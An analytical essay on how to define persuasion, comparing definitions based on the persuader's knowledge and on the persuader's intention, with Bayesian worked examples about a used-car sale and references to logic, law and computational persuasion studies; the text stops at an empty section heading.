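# Defining persuasion: known, intended and actual belief change

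## What a definition of persuasion has to settle

Persuasion is changing someone's mind by communicating with them. Aristotle and Cicero wrote about how to do it, and philosophers, psychologists, economists and scholars of politics and communication still study it. The one who communicates is the persuader, and the one whose beliefs change, or may change, is the persuadee. Economists call them the sender and the receiver.

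The definition of persuasion matters partly because people judge conduct more favourably when it counts as persuasion. *Persuasion as a Political Concept* (Burnell and Reeve, 1984) points out that people accept peaceful persuasion by strike pickets but condemn intimidation, and that most people are outraged to discover that someone has manipulated them but do not mind someone trying to persuade them. A salesman or campaigner whose conduct counts as persuasion therefore starts with a presumption in his favour, but definitions disagree about which conduct counts.

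### Belief, credence and attitude

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. People hold beliefs with more or less confidence, though ordinary speech treats belief as all or nothing, and often a persuader changes only the confidence. Philosophers represent this confidence as a credence, a number from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The credence before a piece of information arrives is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. A prosecutor who raises a juror's credence in the defendant's guilt from 0.6 to 0.95 has clearly achieved something, even though the juror would have said "probably guilty" both before and after.

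How far a credence should move has a standard answer, Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its denial, so a credence of 0.25 makes odds of 1 to 3. Write H for the claim, E for the new evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of seeing E if H is true. Bayes' theorem puts the credence in H after learning E at P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the credence in not-H at P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E). Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

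posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the evidence E fits the claim H than its denial. If E is three times as likely when H is true as when it is false, odds of 1 to 3 become 3 to 3, and the credence rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's credence. The rule describes how a consistent reasoner revises credences. Real listeners may revise theirs too much, too little, or for no reason at all, and people still describe them as persuaded.

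In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) observes that philosophers typically take persuasion to aim at beliefs and perhaps intentions, while psychologists take it to aim at attitudes generally. An attitude, in McKenna's account, is roughly a general evaluation, strong or weak, favourable or unfavourable, of a thing, a person or an abstraction such as freedom. In McKenna's example, a car owner's attitude to the car rests on some mix of beliefs (it is reliable), feelings (driving it is a pleasure) and behaviour (the habit of taking it to the mountains). A persuader could therefore improve the owner's attitude by making the owner feel better about driving the car, without changing any belief about its reliability. Credence is easier to follow through an argument than attitude, because Bayes' rule specifies how credence should change and no comparable rule exists for feelings.

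### O'Keefe's definition and its rivals

In the 2016 edition of his textbook *Persuasion: Theory and Research*, Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", made when the persuadee has some freedom. McKenna treats this definition as representative.

*What is Persuasion?* (Worthington, 2021) reports O'Keefe's view that any sharp definition will strike some people as too broad and others as too narrow, because concepts have grey areas. (Ketchup is a condiment and a burger bun is not, but hummus could be classed either way.) So O'Keefe started from cases that nearly everyone would call persuasion and looked for what they share. He found five features, and Worthington illustrates each.

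Persuasion implies a successful attempt, so "I persuaded her, but I failed" makes no sense. The persuader also intends the result, which is why someone who brought it about by accident has to add the word "accidentally". The persuadee has some freedom, so a student who steals a roommate's textbook has not persuaded the roommate to lend it. The influence works through communication, so pushing a roommate down the stairs does not count as persuading him to clean the kitchen. Finally, the persuadee's mental state changes. If someone persuades Alex to add a communication minor to his degree, the ordinary assumption is that Alex first came to think differently about the minor.

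Together, the five features make up the definition. O'Keefe claims less for it than its form suggests, and Worthington notes that it leaves open how much success persuasion requires and how intentional the effort must be. Suppose a woman tells her roommate to lend her a book or face eviction, and gets the book. She acted on purpose, through words, and changed what her roommate thought it wise to do. Worthington sees no simple answer to whether the roommate had enough freedom for this to be persuasion. O'Keefe's modest claim suits a textbook, which can build its chapters around the clear cases. It is less helpful with a seller who discloses evidence under a legal duty, or a passer-by who overhears an argument. Each of these cases lacks one feature but has the rest, and the dispute is about how much the missing one matters.

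Other textbook definitions omit or replace a feature. Kline's *Persuasion* compares several. Chandler and Munday's *A Dictionary of Media and Communication* (2011) defines persuasion as "an attempt to induce change in an audience's attitudes or behavior". This requires only an attempt, so a campaign that convinced nobody still counts as persuasion. It also makes behaviour a target in its own right, alongside attitudes. Perloff's 2017 textbook likewise describes communicators who "try to convince" others in an atmosphere of choice, and adds that people ultimately persuade themselves. *Persuasive Communication* (2022), an entry in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Psychology, defines the term as covering any message designed to influence people's attitudes or behaviours. Under that definition, a leaflet qualifies even if nobody picks it up. Researchers have good reason to want such a definition,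 because an experimenter comparing ten messages needs a name for all ten before she knows which of them work.

Persuasion does not always change belief and behaviour together. Burnell and Reeve cite findings by Greenwald in the 1960s that it quite often changes a belief without changing behaviour. In their example of the reverse, someone talks a person into acting "against his better judgement" while he still believes the act is immoral. But they add that he also comes to believe he ought to do it. One of his beliefs has therefore changed, so the example gives weaker support for treating behaviour as a separate target than it first seems to.

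### Success and attempt

The dispute over attempts is partly verbal. In an example from Burnell and Reeve, a government minister wants a trade union to call off a strike, and gives its executive a set of reasons for doing so. The executive already knows every one of them. It acquires no new reason, has no cause to alter its decision, and the strike goes ahead. Nobody would say that the minister persuaded the executive to call off the strike. He tried to. In the terms of Bayes' rule, the executive had already taken these arguments into account, so hearing them again multiplies its odds by 1. (It might learn that the minister has nothing better to offer, but that is hardly what he hoped to convey.)

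Yet the executive could come away calling the minister very persuasive, and still strike. Burnell and Reeve use this example to place persuasion between torture and coercion. An act can be torture whether or not the victim talks, but coercion depends on its result, so "A was very coercive, but B was not coerced" sounds wrong. Persuasion can mean either giving reasons or the effect of giving them. Chandler and Munday define the activity and O'Keefe the achievement, and most of the conflict between their definitions disappears once people write "tried to persuade" when they mean the attempt.

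Deciding what counts as success is harder. A persuader may get the persuadee to accept his reasons as good ones, or to act on them, and Burnell and Reeve treat these as separate achievements. If an executive accepted that the minister's new argument was a good one, but found it insufficient and went on strike anyway, the minister would have achieved only the first.

A definition also has to settle whether the change must be in the direction the persuader intended. In another of Burnell and Reeve's examples, a minister tells water workers that a strike would breach their own union's rules, because only 64 per cent of members voted for it and the rules require 66. One wavering member is so impressed by the size of the majority that he joins the strike. Burnell and Reeve hold that it would be misleading to say that the minister persuaded him to strike, but quite proper to say that the minister's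 figures did. They conclude that "A persuaded B" requires A to have succeeded, whereas "B was persuaded" requires only that B came to have reasons he would not otherwise have had. McKenna is stricter, counting an attempt at persuasion as successful only if attitudes move in the direction the persuader intended. Some definitions may disagree because one theorist is analysing the active sentence and another the passive.

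### Where the definitions part

Once attempts are out of the way, four questions remain: what the persuader knew, what the persuader intended, what changed, and by what process.

O'Keefe's five features do not include knowledge. Kline lists the persuader's awareness of trying to influence someone as a main component of persuasion, but a person can be aware of trying without knowing whether the words will work. A knowledge condition in the full sense requires that the persuader knew the communication would change the persuadee's beliefs. This condition can hold even when the persuader isn't trying to influence anyone. For example, a doctor who reads out a test result knows what the patient will believe a moment later, regardless of what she would like him to believe.

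O'Keefe and McKenna agree that persuasion must be intended. If a speaker shifts someone's attitudes without meaning to, McKenna would say that she changed them but did not persuade. Burnell and Reeve again use the passive, this time to allow that someone can be persuaded without anyone intending it. They imagine a chairman of Britain's National Coal Board who sees the head of the carmaker British Leyland avoid an all-out strike by closing plants gradually. He reasons that the same tactic would work for coal pits and copies it. The carmaker's head intended nothing towards him, but Burnell and Reeve allow that the example persuaded him, because he came to have reasons. They reserve the weaker word "influenced" for changes that involve no reasoning.

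A definition of persuasion has to specify whether the change is in behaviour, attitude, all-or-nothing belief or credence. These options set very different thresholds for what counts. A definition in terms of credence counts a move from 0.50 to 0.52. Burnell and Reeve count even a persuadee becoming more or less attached to a position he already held. None of these definitions requires the new belief to be true.

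People disagree most about which processes count as persuasion, because the disputed cases include lies, withheld evidence and pressure. O'Keefe requires communication and some freedom for the persuadee. Burnell and Reeve require reasons, and they exclude threats and offers. A friend who warns a smoker about disease is trying to persuade him. If the friend threatens to end the friendship unless he stops, the smoker has a new reason to stop, but the friend now controls the consequence, and Burnell and Reeve call that bargaining. Rational persuasion is narrower still. On an account by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas that McKenna quotes, the persuader must intentionally bring about the change only by giving reasons, and the persuadee must adopt the attitude because he recognises those reasons. On this account, someone who hears a case for higher taxes, does his own research and comes to agree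 on different grounds has not been rationally persuaded. The disagreement is old. *Change my view*, a paper in the philosophy of science, contrasts a dialectical tradition, in which argument and shared evidence should lead people to agree on the correct view, with a rhetorical tradition concerned with how speakers actually influence audiences.

### One car and seven cases

A single sale is enough to pull these questions apart. A buyer is looking at a used car and has a credence of 0.5 that its gearbox is sound. There is an inspection report, and it is favourable. A favourable report turns up for 80 per cent of cars with sound gearboxes and 20 per cent of cars with unsound ones, and the buyer knows these rates. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. His odds therefore go from 1 to 1 up to 4 to 1, which is a credence of 0.8. A head count gives the same answer. Of 100 such cars, 50 are sound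 and 40 of those get a favourable report; 50 are unsound and 10 of those get one. So 40 of the 50 favourable reports belong to sound cars. (An unfavourable report would have taken him down to 0.2.)

The car is worth 10,000 to him if the gearbox is sound and 4,000 if it is not. Assume that he values a gamble at its average. Then the most he will pay is

- before the report: 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 4,000 = 7,000
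- after the report: 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 8,800

The seller will not take less than 8,000. The report makes a sale possible at any price from 8,000 to 8,800, when no price would have suited them both without it. The buyer will pay 8,000 only if his credence is at least two-thirds. A weaker report that raised his credence only to 0.6, and his top price to 7,600, would have changed his mind a little but would not have changed his behaviour.

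Suppose the report reaches him in a different way each time, but he always takes it at face value and his credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

1. The seller hands over the report only because the law requires it. She knows what a favourable report does to a buyer.
2. The seller shows him the report in order to win the sale.
3. The seller shows him the report in order to win the sale, but with little hope that he will read it. He reads it.
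4. The seller reads the report aloud to someone else, unaware that the buyer is in earshot, and he overhears.
5. The seller has two reports on the car, one favourable and one unfavourable. She shows him the favourable one and withholds the other.
6. The seller has forged the report.
7. The report is true, and the seller shows it to him after hours of wearing pressure to buy.

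## Belief change that the persuader knows will follow

The seller in case 1 gives the buyer a favourable report because the law makes her, and she knows what it will do to him. If knowing is enough, she has persuaded him. A definition built on that idea has three clauses. A persuades B about a claim p when

1. A communicates a message m to B,
2. B's credence in p changes because of m, and
3. A knew, when communicating m, that it would.

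This candidate definition departs from the usual ones. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) notes that contemporary psychology and communication science require the persuader to act intentionally, whereas the third clause requires only that the persuader knows the belief change will follow.

Antonio Yuste-Ginel describes a closely related idea from logic in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues. In his example, a suspect has two alibis and believes that the court can rebut only the second. In fact, the court can rebut the first. If she offers the first alibi, she will wrongly think it persuasive. The logic, which Yuste-Ginel developed with Carlo Proietti, distinguishes acts that persuade from acts that the speaker only thinks will persuade. It also gives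 conditions under which the speaker's beliefs are good enough to guarantee success. These conditions could be a starting point for defining persuasion by the persuader's knowledge, although the chapter does not offer them as a definition.

### The condition in symbols

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, A knows a sentence if it is true in every situation that A, given her information, cannot rule out. Write K_A for "A knows that", Bel_B for "B believes that", and [A: m] for "after A communicates m, it is the case that". (The last piece of notation follows Budzyńska and Kacprzak (2010), in *Changing Probabilistic Beliefs in Persuasion*.) For all-or-nothing belief, the condition is then

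not Bel_B p, and K_A [A: m] Bel_B p

In words, B does not yet believe p, and A knows that B will believe it once she has communicated m.

The actual situation is always among those that a knower cannot rule out, so whatever A knows is true, whereas a mere belief can be false, which was the suspect's problem. If A knows that B will believe p after m, and goes ahead with m, then B comes to believe p. The third clause therefore guarantees success. In the English version, it also implies the whole second clause, because A knows that m will change B's credence. The symbolic version is slightly weaker. It also fits a case in which B was about to read the same news in the paper and would have believed it anyway, so the causal part has to be stated separately.

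For credences, write C₀(p) for B's prior in p and C₁(p) for B's posterior after m. The condition becomes

K_A ( C₁(p) ≠ C₀(p) )

The buyer whose credence goes from 0.5 to 0.8 satisfies this condition, whether or not he would say that he "believes" in the gearbox at 0.8. A does not need to know either number. A seller who has never asked the buyer what he thinks can still know that a favourable report will change his credence. If she also knows that the report will raise it, ≠ becomes >, which is a stronger condition.

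### The case for it

The definition excludes accidental belief change. In case 4 the seller does not know that the buyer can hear her, so she has not persuaded him, even though his credence rises by the same amount as in the other six cases.

It also works without establishing the persuader's motives. Cases 1 and 2 can look identical to a regulator, who could tell them apart only by finding out why the seller handed over the report. A seller who was both obeying the law and hoping for a sale might not be able to say. It is easier to show what she knew. If she has given forty buyers a favourable report and watched most of them make an offer, she knows that such reports tend to lead to offers. The regulator still has to ask about her state of mind, but only about what she believed and on what evidence.

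The best argument for the definition is that people can't avoid responsibility for persuading others by saying they didn't intend to. Suppose an analyst publishes a gloomy note about a bank, knowing that depositors will believe it. When they do, he says he was only informing them and didn't want to change anybody's mind. That may be true, but it sounds like an evasion. Under a definition based on knowledge, he still persuaded them, because he knew they would believe the note.

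But he can be responsible for what the depositors came to believe without having persuaded them. We can hold a driver responsible for knowingly soaking a pedestrian without having a special verb for what she did. The argument shows that foreseen belief change matters morally, but not that it should be called "persuasion".

### Compelled disclosure, diagnosis and small talk

Case 1 is the obvious problem for the definition, because the seller would have handed over an unfavourable report just as promptly. It seems more natural to say that the report persuaded the buyer and that the seller complied with the law. A defender of the definition can reply that this is a prejudice in favour of good motives, and that the buyer is in the same position either way. The buyer's position is the same, but "persuade" describes what the seller did.

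The doctor who reads out a test result also meets all three clauses. If the result is cancer and the patient believes her, few people would say that she persuaded him he had it. The reason seems to be that he didn't need convincing. A missing intention wouldn't explain it, because doctors usually do want their patients to believe the diagnosis. If the patient had insisted that the laboratory had mixed up the samples, and she had gone through the scans with him until he accepted the result, people would say that she persuaded him.

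The definition also covers most ordinary conversation. A woman who asks a stranger for the time knows he will come to believe that she wants to know the time. Taken literally, the three clauses imply that she persuades him of this. Restricting p to claims that B doubts, or that the two of them dispute, would exclude both this case and the doctor's, but not case 1, where the buyer is in real doubt about the gearbox.

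### Persuading against the odds

In case 3 the seller thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the buyer will read the report. He reads it and is convinced. Almost anyone would say that she persuaded him, but she did not know that she would, because nobody knows something they think is unlikely. Most advocates are in a milder version of the same position. The prosecutor who moved a juror from 0.6 to 0.95 may have expected to do so, but after a few surprising verdicts she could hardly claim to have known. A definition that requires such knowledge therefore excludes most courtroom speeches, which are among the clearest cases of persuasion.

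The natural repair replaces knowledge with a credence above some threshold t:

A's credence that C₁(p) ≠ C₀(p) is at least t

A high credence can be mistaken, so the threshold version needs the second clause, which requires that B's credence actually change because of m. If t is 0.9, the confident prosecutor counts as persuading. So does a seller who is sure that the buyer will read the report because she thinks he is careful, when in fact he is careless and reads it out of boredom. She was right by luck, so she didn't know he would read it, but it would be odd to deny that she persuaded him. The threshold version handles both cases better than the version that requires knowledge.

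A credence threshold t does not solve the problem with case 3. The seller's credence there is 0.1, so the case counts as persuasion only if t is 0.1 or lower. Suppose that in case 4 the seller, reading the report aloud to someone else, thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the buyer can hear, and doesn't care whether he does. He hears, and his credence rises to 0.8. Her credence and the effect on him are the same as in case 3, so any value of t that counts case 3 also counts this one. The difference is that in case 3 she was trying to convince him.

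With a large audience, a probability threshold can give different results for the group and for each of its members. Suppose the seller sends the report to fifty buyers and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reading it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. She can be almost certain that she will change someone's mind, while thinking it unlikely that she will change any given buyer's. At a threshold of 0.9, she therefore counts as persuading someone, although no individual buyer counts as persuaded.

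### Foresight and purpose in law and ethics

Criminal lawyers have long had to separate what people foresee from what they aim at. Under the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a template for state legislation, a person causes a result purposely if causing it is his conscious object, and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. In a stock example, a man blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows that they will die. Under the Code he is guilty of murder, as he would be if he had wanted them dead. Since the House of Lords decided *Woollin* in 1998, English law has reached a similar result by allowing a jury to find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and he realised it.

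This supports the claim that people should answer for effects they foresaw. It gives less support to defining persuasion by knowledge, because knowledge is not enough for some offences in the Code, which require purpose. One of these is solicitation, the offence closest to persuasion. A person commits it only if he commands, encourages or requests someone else to commit a crime, and does so with the purpose of promoting or facilitating that crime. Suppose a man mentions at dinner that the neighbours are away, practically certain that his cousin will see this as a reason to burgle them. He has not solicited the burglary unless he wanted it to happen.

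One part of the legal idea carries over. The Code requires practical certainty, a threshold close to 1, and the prosecution must prove separately that the result occurred. A careful version of the knowledge condition would likewise require the persuader to be practically certain that the belief change will follow, and would separately require that it occurs. This version would be easier to apply than strict knowledge and would still exclude case 3.

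In ethics, the doctrine of double effect also depends on the difference between foresight and purpose. Philosophers usually trace it to Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. The good must be great enough to justify the harm. The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve his pain, foreseeing that it may shorten his life.

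The seller in case 1 fits this pattern. She aims to obey the law, and the buyer's new belief is a side effect. The doctrine doesn't directly apply to her, because it concerns whether harms are permissible, and a well-founded belief about a gearbox is not a harm. But people who accept the doctrine think that foreseeing an effect and aiming at it are morally different, which gives them a reason to want different words for the two. People who reject it, including most consequentialists, have less reason to avoid calling both persuasion. Even they may want a description of the seller's action to show that she wasn't trying to convince anyone.

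### Knowing that a belief will change, and which way

Suppose instead that the inspector gives the seller the report in a sealed envelope and she passes it on unread. She knows that the buyer will open it and that his credence will go to either 0.8 or 0.2. This satisfies the version with ≠, so by that version she persuades him about the gearbox even if the report is bad and he decides not to buy. It doesn't satisfy the version with >, because she doesn't know that his credence will rise. Anyone who agrees with McKenna that persuasion must move people in the intended direction needs something like the version with >, but a persuader often can't know that a rational listener's credence will rise.

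Distrust can also keep a persuader from knowing which way a belief will move. Budzyńska and Kacprzak began with a logic by Barteld Kooi in which a public announcement makes everyone certain of what it states, except those who had given it probability 0. Anyone who understood this would know the effect of nearly every announcement in advance, so the knowledge condition would be trivial to meet. Budzyńska and Kacprzak saw this as a limitation for a model of persuasion, and they added a number for how much each listener trusts each speaker: 1 for complete trust, ½ for indifference, and 0 for a listener who thinks the speaker is a liar.

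In their example, a safe opens only with the right two of five numbered keys. John holds keys 3 and 5, which are the right ones, but he doesn't know that. There are ten possible pairs, so his credence that he holds the right pair is 1/10. Ann wants key 3 and falsely tells him that the safe needs one odd key and one even key, a description that fits six of the ten pairs.

| John's attitude to Ann | Credence in what she told him | Credence that he holds the right keys |
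|---|---|---|
| Before she speaks | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| Trusts her | 1 | 0 |
| Is indifferent | 6/10 | 1/10 |
| Takes her for a liar | 0 | 1/4 |

The 1/4 comes from the four pairs that remain once John has ruled out every odd-and-even pair. If Ann knows only that John is not indifferent to her, she knows that she will change his mind but not in which direction. If she cannot rule out indifference, she doesn't know whether she will change his mind at all.

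Budzyńska and Kacprzak's formulas for persuasion don't require the persuader to know that belief change will follow. A typical formula in their earlier system, the Logic of Actions and Graded Beliefs, means that after one agent performs certain actions, another *may* believe a claim to a given degree. The degree is the number of scenarios the listener considers possible in which the claim is true, divided by the total number he considers possible. Expressing the knowledge condition would mean changing "may" to "will" and putting "the persuader knows that" in front. The same group stated an interest in attempts to persuade, and *Modeling persuasiveness*, by Budzynska, Kacprzak and Rembelski, describes a persuader who tries to influence an audience's beliefs. *A logic for strategies in persuasion dialogue games* (2012) later added operators for reasoning about strategies and success. These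 would also need a knowledge clause, since a player can have a winning strategy without knowing which one it is.

### Programs that estimate what the persuadee believes

A persuader can know the result in advance if the audience has published its rules. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, build on a model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which the listener announces a set of rules and commits to granting any request whose stated facts satisfy them. In one example with three yes-or-no questions, the rules accept only two of the eight possible sets of answers, which are three noes and a yes followed by two noes. A speaker whose true answers are no, no and yes sees that the rules require a third no after his first two. He changes his last answer, knowing that the listener will accept it.

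A persuader can rarely be sure how an audience will respond, so she has to estimate. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) defines the persuasive value of a message as the natural logarithm of the credence that a literal-minded listener would have in the speaker's claim after receiving it. For the car, showing the favourable report scores ln 0.8 (about −0.22), saying nothing scores ln 0.5 (about −0.69), and showing an unfavourable report scores ln 0.2 (about −1.61). A seller who wants the sale therefore shows the favourable report. But she may misjudge the buyer. If he suspects her motives and the evidence she shows is weak, he may infer that she has nothing stronger and become less confident in her claim than before.

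The prediction also depends on how the persuader thinks beliefs respond to arguments. Potyka, Polberg and Hunter (2019), in *Polynomial-time Updates of Epistemic States in a Fragment of Probabilistic Epistemic Argumentation*, give an example of a person who believes two unrelated arguments to degrees 0.6 and 0.7. If the person becomes certain of the first, one standard rule, which changes the whole set of probabilities as little as possible, lowers belief in the second to 0.6, and another lowers it to two-thirds. Potyka and his co-authors find both results counterintuitive and propose a rule that leaves it at 0.7. A program that used either standard rule would therefore predict a drop in belief in the second argument, while one that used their rule would predict no change.

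In *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021) tested a program of this kind on people. The topic was whether British universities should keep charging fees of £9,000 a year. The program chose from 146 prepared arguments and started with data about how strongly other people believed each one. For the argument that everyone should contribute to university education because it benefits the whole economy, the data suggested two groups of people. The larger group, with a weight of 85 per cent, had credences clustered around 0.5, and the smaller had mostly extreme views. So the program had a spread of possible starting credences for each new user, whereas a persuader who knew the user well would have had something closer to a single number.

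At each turn, the program ran 1,000 simulations of how the conversation might continue. It scored each by the user's predicted final belief and by how well the arguments matched the user's likely concerns, such as student debt or fairness, which it inferred from a personality test and background questions. It then chose the most promising counterargument. A baseline program picked its counterarguments at random. Users replied by choosing objections from a menu, and they rated their view of abolishing the fees on a slider from −3 to 3 before and after the conversation. Both programs always argued against the user's initial position.

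The average change was 0.162 points for the 126 people who talked to the advanced program and 0.139 for the 119 who talked to the baseline. Only the first change was statistically significant, which does not by itself show that the advanced program was better. The difference between the two, 0.023 points on a six-point scale, is tiny, and Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest. About 52 per cent of the advanced program's users moved towards its position, 41 per cent moved away, and 7 per cent did not move.

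If the knowledge condition includes the direction of the change, the program persuaded nobody, not even the 52 per cent, because its estimates were not enough for it to know which way a given user would move. If the condition requires only knowledge that some change will follow, someone who ran the program again with these figures could put the chance that a user's rating would change at about 93 per cent. With a threshold of 0.9, that person would count as persuading the users who moved away from the program's position as well as those who moved towards it, provided that the conversation caused the change. For many users it may not have, because the slider moved in steps of a hundredth of a point, and people who rate the same question twice on such a scale will seldom choose the same number, whatever they are told in between.

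## Belief change that the persuader intends

The seller in case 3 does not know that she will convince the buyer, but she is certainly trying to. Under the intention condition, trying is what matters. A persuades B about a claim p when

1. A communicates a message m to B,
2. A does so in order to move B's credence in p in a certain direction, and
3. B's credence moves in that direction because of m.

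Case 3 meets all three clauses once the buyer reads the report, even if that was unlikely. Case 1 fails the second clause because the seller handed over the report only to comply with the law. The case of a seller who reads the report aloud without caring whether the buyer overhears also fails the second clause.

### Why intention might matter

Rose (2025), in the textbook *Communication in Practice*, imagines walking through a student lounge, seeing someone asleep on a couch and deciding to take a nap. He asks what wouldn't count as persuasion if people could persuade in their sleep, and so includes "intended" in his definition. The example is a problem for definitions based only on effect, but it gives no reason to prefer intention to knowledge, since the sleeper neither intends the effect nor knows about it.

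A better argument is that people plan persuasion, adjust it and give up on it, which they can do only if they have a result in view. If the buyer in case 2 frowns at the report, the seller will vouch for the inspector or offer to ring him. In case 1 the frown makes no difference to her, because she met her obligation when she handed over the report. McKenna therefore has good reason to treat persuasion as intentional.

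The condition is less successful at separating persuading from informing. A doctor who reads out a test result usually wants her patient to believe he has cancer if he does, and to believe he doesn't if he doesn't. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give an example with the same structure, in which a spy wants enemy submarines to sail east if the minefield is to the east and west if it is to the west. They count him as intending whichever course he brings about, and by the same reasoning the doctor intends the belief she produces.

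A stricter condition could require the speaker to want p believed whether or not it is true. That would exclude the doctor, but also a scientist who argues that a vaccine is safe and would have argued the opposite if the trials had gone badly, even though she is plainly trying to persuade people. So the intention condition excludes people who inform others under compulsion or with indifference, but includes those who want to be believed. To exclude the doctor as well, a definition still needs a condition about whether the listener was in doubt.

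### Which way the belief moves

The second and third clauses include McKenna's requirement that the belief change as the persuader intended. If the seller hoped the sealed report was favourable, and it isn't, she has changed the buyer's mind but has not persuaded him of anything she wanted him to believe.

Whether a persuader has moved a belief in the direction she intended depends on the baseline. Suppose the buyer's credence is already 0.8 when a rival dealer sends him an unfavourable report by a second inspector. The seller sends a favourable one by a third, and he opens both together. If the inspectors err independently and are equally reliable, the unfavourable report divides his odds by 4 and the favourable one multiplies them by 4, so he stays at 0.8. Compared with his initial credence, she achieved nothing. But without her report he would have dropped to 0.5, so compared with that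 she raised his credence by 0.3, as she intended. For persuasion, what he would have believed without her report is the better baseline. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find a similar problem in measuring harm, because people's beliefs and preferences change even when nobody manipulates them, which makes their initial state a poor baseline.

### Ends, means and side effects

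The seller in case 2 wants the buyer to hold a belief about gearboxes only as a means to getting his money. She would be just as pleased if he bought the car for its colour. Other persuaders want the belief for its own sake. For example, a man who tells a depressed friend that other people like her may only want her to believe it. In case 1, the buyer's belief is a side effect that the seller accepts.

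English law treats the means a person uses to reach a goal as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, regardless of his aim. A definition of persuasion also has to include belief change that is intended as a means. Otherwise it would exclude most salesmen and barristers, who change people's beliefs in order to make a sale or win a case.

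Side effects are harder to classify. Ashton's term "oblique intent" includes the virtually certain results covered by *Woollin*, and also side effects that are almost certain only if the person achieves her aim. Suppose the seller in case 3 knows that the buyer tells his wife everything. The wife is unlikely to be convinced, but she almost certainly will be if the buyer is. The seller therefore obliquely intends to change the wife's mind. In case 1, the seller obliquely intends to change the buyer's mind.

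In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that a narrow definition of intent can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. But if the intention condition is read widely enough to avoid this, foreseeing the belief change is enough, and case 1 counts as persuasion again. Defenders of the condition therefore need the narrow sense, in which the persuader wants the belief change as an end or a means.

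### Does the listener have to notice?

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Meaning" (1957) that a speaker who means something by an utterance intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. In Grice's example, someone shows Mr X either a photograph or a drawing of his wife being too familiar with another man. The photograph would convince Mr X even if he found it lying in a drawer, but the drawing is poor evidence unless he realises that the artist is trying to tell him something.

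The inspection report works like the photograph. If the seller leaves it on the passenger seat for the buyer to find, it raises his credence to 0.8 whether or not he guesses why it is there. Her assurance that the gearbox is sound works like the drawing, because he has to see that she is trying to tell him something. So people can be persuaded by evidence without recognising the persuader's intention, but they normally have to recognise it to be persuaded by her word.

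Carroll and colleagues observe that the persuaded party is "generally aware" of the attempt, and treat covertness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. The qualifier "generally" seems right, because people can be persuaded without noticing the attempt. McKenna describes a video about factory farming whose makers leave its moral reasons unstated, and a viewer could respond to those reasons without thinking about the makers. A strict Gricean might reply that the seller who leaves a report on the seat has not communicated at all. That reply would build the recognition requirement into the first clause of the definition, and whether the seller persuaded the buyer would then depend on whether she handed him the report or left it where he would look.

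### Holding the buyer's response fixed

Ward and colleagues offer a test for what someone intended, and it doesn't depend on her own account. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome o, the agent intended o if

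EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with o fixed as it would be after a)

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. In words, once o is guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the idea to a causal game, a model that combines a diagram of causes with players' choices and payoffs. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. He chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits his type, which is retreating if he is weak. In equilibrium he always defends, and the opponent would attack only if he retreated. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating. If the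 opponent were certain not to attack whatever he did, he would get 3 by retreating and would do that instead, so in equilibrium he defends in order to prevent the attack.

The same steps work for the car. Suppose the price would be 8,400, which is 400 more than the seller's minimum, and she would pay 10 to avoid the trouble of digging out the report. In case 1, she also has a second buyer who would pay the same price, so she gains nothing by selling to this one, and she would be fined 1,000 for withholding the report. In cases 2 and 3, she doesn't have to show it.

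| | Shows the report | Keeps it back | Keeps it back, but his credence rises anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | −10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Case 2 | 390 | 0 | 400 |
| Case 3 | 30 | 0 | 40 |

In case 2, if the buyer's credence is fixed at 0.8, withholding the report is worth 400 and showing it is worth 390. She would then have withheld it, so she showed it in order to convince him. In case 1, she would still show the report if his credence were fixed. If the authorities waived the fine, withholding the report would cost her nothing and showing it would cost her 10, so she showed it to avoid the fine. Case 3 is like case 2. The chance of a sale is worth 40 to her (a tenth of 400), but she would not make the effort if he were going to be convinced in exactly the same circumstances without her help.

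### Other formal definitions

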